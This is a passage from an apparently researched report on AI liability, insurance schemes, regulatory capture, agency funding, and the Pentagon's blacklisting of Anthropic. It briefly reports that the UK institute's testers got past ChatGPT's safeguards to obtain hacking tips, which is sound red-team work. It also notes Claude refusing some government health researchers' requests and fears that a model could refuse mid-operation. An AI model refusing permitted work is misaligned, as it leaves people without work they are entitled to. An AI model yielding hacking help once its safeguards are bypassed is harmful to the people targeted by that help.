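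Contracts may also limit how much a business can recover. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of flights in 2024, and Delta Air Lines sued for more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited what it owed to a few million dollars. A judge let most of Delta's suit go ahead in 2025. Many AI customers have signed similar contracts. A victim with no such contract, such as Hugging Face, would still have to show that OpenAI was careless or that testing an agent with hacking skills is dangerous enough for strict liability.

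Some legislatures are settling these questions themselves. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously. A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts may order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if they refuse. Only individuals can claim under it, so the directive would not have helped a company like Hugging Face. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would define AI systems as products throughout the United States.

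Safety rules also make lawsuits easier. A jury deciding whether an AI company took reasonable care can compare the company's conduct with a published standard, and in many American states breaking a safety law counts as negligence. Shavell notes that obeying the rules generally doesn't protect a company from being sued. A statute that made compliance a complete defence would remove the extra care that liability produces in the top two rows of his example.

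### How nuclear operators guarantee payment

Compulsory insurance helps ensure that victims are paid even if the company that harmed them can't pay. The insurer sets aside money for claims and can charge a careless client more, so the company pays every year for the risk of an unlikely disaster. Governments can also demand other financial guarantees. Owners of oil tankers, for example, must prove that they could pay for a spill before their ships may use American ports.

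The best-developed liability scheme for catastrophes is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. A government study that year estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million, and electricity companies and reactor makers wouldn't build on those terms. Congress therefore added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. It has since shifted most of the burden to the operators of large reactors.

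1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the claims exceed that, the operators of all the large reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident. They pay in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor.
3. With about 95 reactors and a surcharge for legal costs, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider what more the victims need.

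The scheme also simplifies claims. The operator's cover extends to its suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which firm made a faulty part. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an extraordinary accident, the operator can no longer argue that it wasn't negligent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days, and the insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The commission did not declare that accident extraordinary, so other claimants had to prove their cases in court, and some suits lasted more than 20 years.

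Critics call the American cap on nuclear operators' liability a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure the harm above it. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had no such cap, needed government support to pay compensation after the 2011 disaster. It has paid more than 10 trillion yen (over $60 billion), roughly four times the American limit. Insurance did not replace regulation in the American nuclear industry, where an operator also needs a federal licence before it can run a reactor.

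### Nuclear-style insurance for AI

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that developers of frontier models should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes and be required to insure against that liability. The Common Dreams article proposes that Congress make insurance and compensation funds, scaled to plausible harm, a condition of a federal licence.

Suppose ten developers formed a pool like the nuclear operators' and each promised up to $5 billion after any member's accident. The pool would fully compensate the victims of the invented $50 billion accident. The company that caused it would still pay only a tenth, so the pool alone wouldn't give it enough reason to wait. But the other nine would expect to save $450 million between them if it waited, more than twice the cost of the delay. They would have good reason to inspect one another and to press for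 expulsion or higher contributions, as nuclear operators do through their institute. AI companies might resist inspection by rivals, so they would probably need a neutral inspector.

Insurers are less ready than the proposals assume. They set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. One flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of their clients on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. The government could cover losses above a certain level, as it did for nuclear power, but it would then need its own way to judge which companies were risky, or taxpayers would be subsidizing the careless ones.

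A pool would also leave gaps. A small company may be unable to afford the premium even though its model is dangerous, and a foreign company that publishes open weights may never join. No fund can compensate people for a catastrophe that destroys the society paying into it. The Common Dreams article concludes that only permission in advance works for such harm. The article also proposes making directors personally liable for approving a model without due care, with no help from the company or its insurers. Directors couldn't pay for a catastrophe either, but the risk of personal ruin might influence them when the company's potential losses do not. It might also make them less willing to put warnings in writing.

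Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has suggested charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model caused a small accident that could have been a disaster, a jury could add punitive damages for that risk. For an accident that did $1 million of harm but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $50 billion, the extra charge would be $50 million. The company would pay while it still had the money, and would have a reason to prevent small accidents too. But the jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, using evidence that comes mostly from the defendant.

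## How government oversight fails: capture, weakness and political misuse

A regulator could fill the gaps that lawsuits and insurance leave, but only if it does its job. Some regulators have come to serve the industry they oversee. Others have lacked the staff to check what companies told them, or have let politicians overrule scientists. AI oversight could fail in all these ways, and in 2026 the US government blacklisted an AI company that refused to drop two of its own safety limits.

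### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want.

1. A government can do things that no company can. It can tax people, ban a product or forbid newcomers to enter a trade.
2. An industry can profit from those powers, so it has a reason to seek them.
3. A few companies collect the gains, while everybody else shares the cost. Suppose a rule adds $3 a year to the bills of 200 million customers, and six companies split the $600 million. Each gains $100 million a year and can easily afford lobbyists. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $3.
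4. Politicians need votes and money. The industry can supply both, while most voters have never heard of the rule.
5. The industry therefore tends to win, and the agency ends up working for it.

Stigler listed four favours that an industry might want. The last column shows what each could look like for AI.

| Favour | Stigler's kind of example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Airmail subsidies for airlines | Limits on liability |
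| Fewer new rivals | The Civil Aeronautics Board had let in no new major airline since 1938 | A licence that start-ups can't afford |
| Weaker substitutes | Butter producers' campaigns against margarine | Restrictions on open-weight models |
| Higher prices | Government control of freight rates | An agreement to release models more slowly |

Stigler's theory explains some agencies much better than others. In 1978 Congress took away the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of fares and routes, although most big airlines objected. Car makers fought airbags for years but eventually had to install them. Stigler was writing mainly about prices and entry, so his list is most useful for spotting suspicious clauses in a safety law.

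### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has always relied on outsiders to check some of the work on new aircraft. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do everything itself. The FAA used to appoint the people who acted for it individually, but since 2009 Boeing has run its own unit of such staff. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

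The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down, relying on a single sensor. Boeing first limited the software to moving the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that controls pitch, by 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots needed. The FAA at first planned to delegate 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

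In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

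Weakness explains part of this, since 45 FAA staff can't follow the work of 1,500 people at Boeing. Capture probably explains some of the rest. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing staff who answered reported undue pressure in their work for the FAA. After industry lobbying, Congress also passed a law that made it harder for the agency to take back work it had delegated to manufacturers. Trump signed it three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

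Congress changed course in 2020 and required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it at Boeing. Companies that put pressure on them now face fines. The agency can't delegate the review of novel safety-critical features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also stopped FAA staff from earning bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules. These changes address the design failures, but they did not prevent the panel blowout of January 2024, which was caused by a fault in assembly. The FAA then put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped MAX production.

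Under the FRONTIER Act, each AI company would hire its own verifier, as in the old arrangement. Assigning verifiers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would help. The FAA's reforms suggest that officials should also check the most novel dangers themselves.

### The additive exemption

In 1958, Congress exempted ingredients that experts generally recognize as safe from the petition process, partly so that nobody would need a petition for salt or vinegar. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, counted 766 new food chemicals from 2000 to 2021. Companies filed a full petition for only 10 and used the exemption for the other 756, though they told the FDA about many of those. Researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2011 that companies had declared about 1,000 substances safe without telling the agency.

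If a company notifies the FDA about a food ingredient and the reviewers raise doubts, it can withdraw its notice and still sell the ingredient on its own judgement that it is safe. The FDA can act afterwards, but only if it learns that the ingredient is in food.

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore closing this route, and the agency began work on a rule that would make companies notify it. The rule would be a modest change, because a notice doesn't need an official's approval. A similar duty would suit AI laws that exempt minor changes to a model. The company would file a short explanation whenever it used the exemption, so officials could see how often this happened and check a sample.

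### Whether AI companies want rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. He calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, the Canadian start-up that came last in the comparison of safety frameworks. He called the big laboratories' plans "a cartel by any other name", according to The New Republic. A Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial reprinted in the Times Leader compares the companies to a power utility defending its monopoly and warns that new rules could also protect them from lawsuits.

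*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026), by Fortune's AI editor Jeremy Kahn, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He writes that big restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

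The proposed thresholds support Amodei more than Sacks. Most of the heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's provisions on verifiers start at $5 billion. Cohere's revenue was reportedly about $240 million in 2025, below both thresholds. Anthropic's was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, 130 times the lower one. A $1 million audit would cost a company at the lower threshold 0.2% of its revenue, compared with 0.0015% for Anthropic, so the burden is heavier for the smaller firm. But a company with $500 million in revenue already spends far more than $1 million on training a competitive model.

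Fatima Khan is less sure about OpenAI's blueprint, which promises to protect start-ups but doesn't specify a threshold. She writes that the required audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up reached the frontier. She thinks the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

Other parts of the companies' plans come closer to Stigler's list. An antitrust exemption would let the leading companies meet and write standards that later entrants have to follow. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods together with the firms it would measure. Fatima Khan calls this a design choice, because the government could instead acquire its own access, methods and staff. The New Republic's columnist considers bank supervisors a classic case of capture, so he also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with them. He would prefer something like the Consumer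 Financial Protection Bureau, which focuses on bank customers.

A cap on capability is less clearly a case of regulatory capture. It would bind the leading companies first and give rivals like Cohere time to catch up, which a cartel would not normally want, but it would also save the leaders money on training.

The companies' lobbying doesn't fit Sacks's charge very well either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for a weaker version, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, covering many issues besides AI, and OpenAI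 and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

Most of the known money has therefore gone towards preventing strict rules. That can also be a form of capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, calls it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against rivals. The book sets a high standard of proof, asking critics to show that the industry pushed for a policy, that the policy serves the industry and that the public loses by it. Nobody can show that yet for a federal AI law, because Congress hasn't passed one.

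### Agencies that are too small

An honest regulator can still miss most of the important problems. In 2010 the Minerals Management Service had about 60 inspectors for roughly 3,500 oil and gas platforms and rigs in the Gulf of Mexico. It also collected the government's royalties from drilling, so the officials who set its budget had reason to value output. That April the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest accidental marine oil spill in history. The government then moved safety regulation into a separate bureau. Congress let the bureau charge for inspections and pay some specialists up to 25% more, but the bureau still had trouble filling engineering posts for years.

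The government's AI testers are much smaller than the older safety agencies. The figures for those agencies are approximate.

| Body | Staff | Money per year |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 20,000 before job cuts in 2025 | $7 billion, nearly half of it from industry fees |
| FAA's safety branch | 7,500 | $1.8 billion |
| NHTSA | 770 before cuts in 2025, 550 planned after them | $1.3 billion, mostly grants to states |
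| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million, or roughly $85 million |
| CAISI | Perhaps 40, if it spent everything on staff | $10 million |
| Anthropic | Several thousand | $65 billion in revenue |

The estimate for CAISI assumes each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget a little higher, at $15 million, and estimates it needs at least $84 million. Anthropic earns $10 million in about 80 minutes.

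Comparing an agency's budget with a company's revenue can mislead, since the FDA is also tiny compared with the drug industry. But the FDA has months to review a drug, while AI reviewers might have only weeks before a model went on sale anyway. Evaluators who spend too little on computing can also underestimate a model's hacking skills, according to a July warning from the British institute reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded agency could therefore finish on time and wrongly clear a dangerous model.

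Good staff can work fast. The British institute's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The institute shared its results with OpenAI, which tried to fix the problem.

The AI Security Institute has recruited leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The United States could do more of this, since a 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientists up to $400,000, the president's salary. But staff can leave faster than an agency replaces them. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA is now hiring hundreds of people, and that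 about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance in September.

The FDA charges more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug with clinical data. Charging $4 million each to review 20 AI models a year would raise $80 million, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate. But the FDA negotiates the terms of its fees with the industry every five years, and researchers still disagree about whether the resulting deadlines have let through riskier drugs. Congress could instead set an AI levy by a fixed formula, so that the agency testing the models wouldn't have to bargain with the companies that build them.

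The government could also draw on specialists in the weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, but Fatima Khan notes that it lacks working arrangements for sharing their classified knowledge with AI testers. She thinks government testing might still be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

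### Approval as a political weapon

Politicians have interfered with the FDA under both parties. In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let women buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. The agency refused, and government auditors later found that senior managers had handled the decision in an unusual way. In 2011 the FDA was ready to lift the remaining age limit, but President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency. A federal judge ordered the government to drop the limit in 2013, calling her decision political and scientifically unjustified.

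A government with the power to hold back AI models could use it to reward friendly companies, punish critics or demand fewer safeguards. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a clear warning, because the company's limits were stricter than the government's.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

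| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | Officials ask it to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gives up most of its restrictions but keeps the two bans |
| 24 February 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with it |
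| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two different laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 27 August | The California judge, Rita Lin, rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the second law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

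Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both essential to national security and a danger to it.

#### The government's case

Pentagon officials argued that a supplier should not have a say in how the military fights. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted to restrict the department beyond what the law requires. He also said its executives had told him the Pentagon would have to call for permission in real time to make an exception to one of the company's bans. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends his position, arguing that officials who answer to voters must decide how to wage war and that a vendor that can withhold technology creates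 a risk even if it means no harm.

The Washington judges largely agreed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from government health researchers. It held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

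#### Anthropic's case

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The Pentagon no longer claimed that the company could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it. The Pentagon's entire written justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum. The day after the designation became formal, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The health researchers' problem arose with the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix it.

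In Washington, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Technology trade groups that supported Anthropic in court share her view. One of them, CCIA, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Pentagon could now use the power to coerce other suppliers.

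#### Where the case stands

The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Anthropic therefore remains shut out of Pentagon contracts under the second law, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first designation and related measures at other agencies. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

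The Pentagon has a strong argument for refusing to buy Claude itself. Lin herself wrote that it may choose any supplier it likes, and generals can reasonably avoid a product whose maker objects to some of their plans. The Pentagon has a much weaker argument for stopping military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. A licensing agency could put more pressure on a company than a customer can, because it could keep a model off the whole market until the company dropped a safeguard. An AI law could forbid officials to make weaker safeguards a condition of approval.

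### Safeguards that have worked elsewhere

**Limited grounds for refusal.** In the Anthropic cases, the company won under the narrower definition and lost under the broader one on almost the same facts, which shows how much the wording of a power matters. A phrase such as "national security risk" would give an AI agency wide discretion. Listing specific dangers and requiring evidence for each would limit that discretion, but the agency would then need another way to act on unforeseen dangers, such as a short-term emergency order.

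**Judicial review.** Courts have corrected safety regulators both for being too strict and for being too lenient. In 1981 NHTSA cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts, while the car industry was in financial trouble. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency hadn't properly explained its decision. NHTSA issued a new version of the rule the next year. The insurers could sue because they paid for injuries. If an AI law let only the developer appeal, nobody could challenge an agency for being too lenient.

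Court review can be slow, though. Women's health groups first petitioned for over-the-counter Plan B in 2001 and waited 12 years. Judges also defer to the government on security. In April the Washington court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case went on, contrasting the financial harm to one company with judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that challenged the National Security Agency under the American AI Security Act could expect judges to defer to the agency in a similar way, though they might defer less to a civilian agency.

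A regulator's decisions are easier to check when it publishes its reasons. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of its letters refusing to approve drugs with what the companies had announced. The press releases contained only 14% of the points in the letters. In 2025 the agency began publishing many such letters itself. For AI models, officials could publish their reasons for both approvals and refusals, with dangerous details removed. The Trump administration has kept even its testing framework secret, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike.

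After the FAA let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft that had missed safety inspections, it introduced a two-year cooling-off period during which former inspectors could not represent airlines before it. The evidence that officials favour future employers is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private firms had generally pursued cases harder, perhaps to show their skills. Neither study tested a cooling-off period. A long ban could keep out the people an AI agency needs, since many of them come from the companies and expect to go back. A one-year ban on contacting former colleagues, with a permanent ban on switching sides in a case, would follow existing federal rules for senior officials.

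State laws can protect consumers when federal regulators are slow to act. In October 2023, California banned four food additives, starting in 2027. The FDA had allowed two of them, Red No. 3 and brominated vegetable oil, for decades despite doubts about their safety. The FDA withdrew approval of the oil in July 2024 and of the dye in January 2025. The agency had already been reviewing both, so California's ban was not the only cause, but food companies had begun changing their recipes before the federal government acted.

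The state AI laws could work in a similar way if a federal agency became too weak or too friendly to the industry. Attorneys general could still sue a company for breaking its own framework, unless Congress had overridden those laws, as OpenAI proposes. States can be captured too, and one of Stigler's examples was the state boards that license trades. An industry would find it harder to win over several governments than one, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules.
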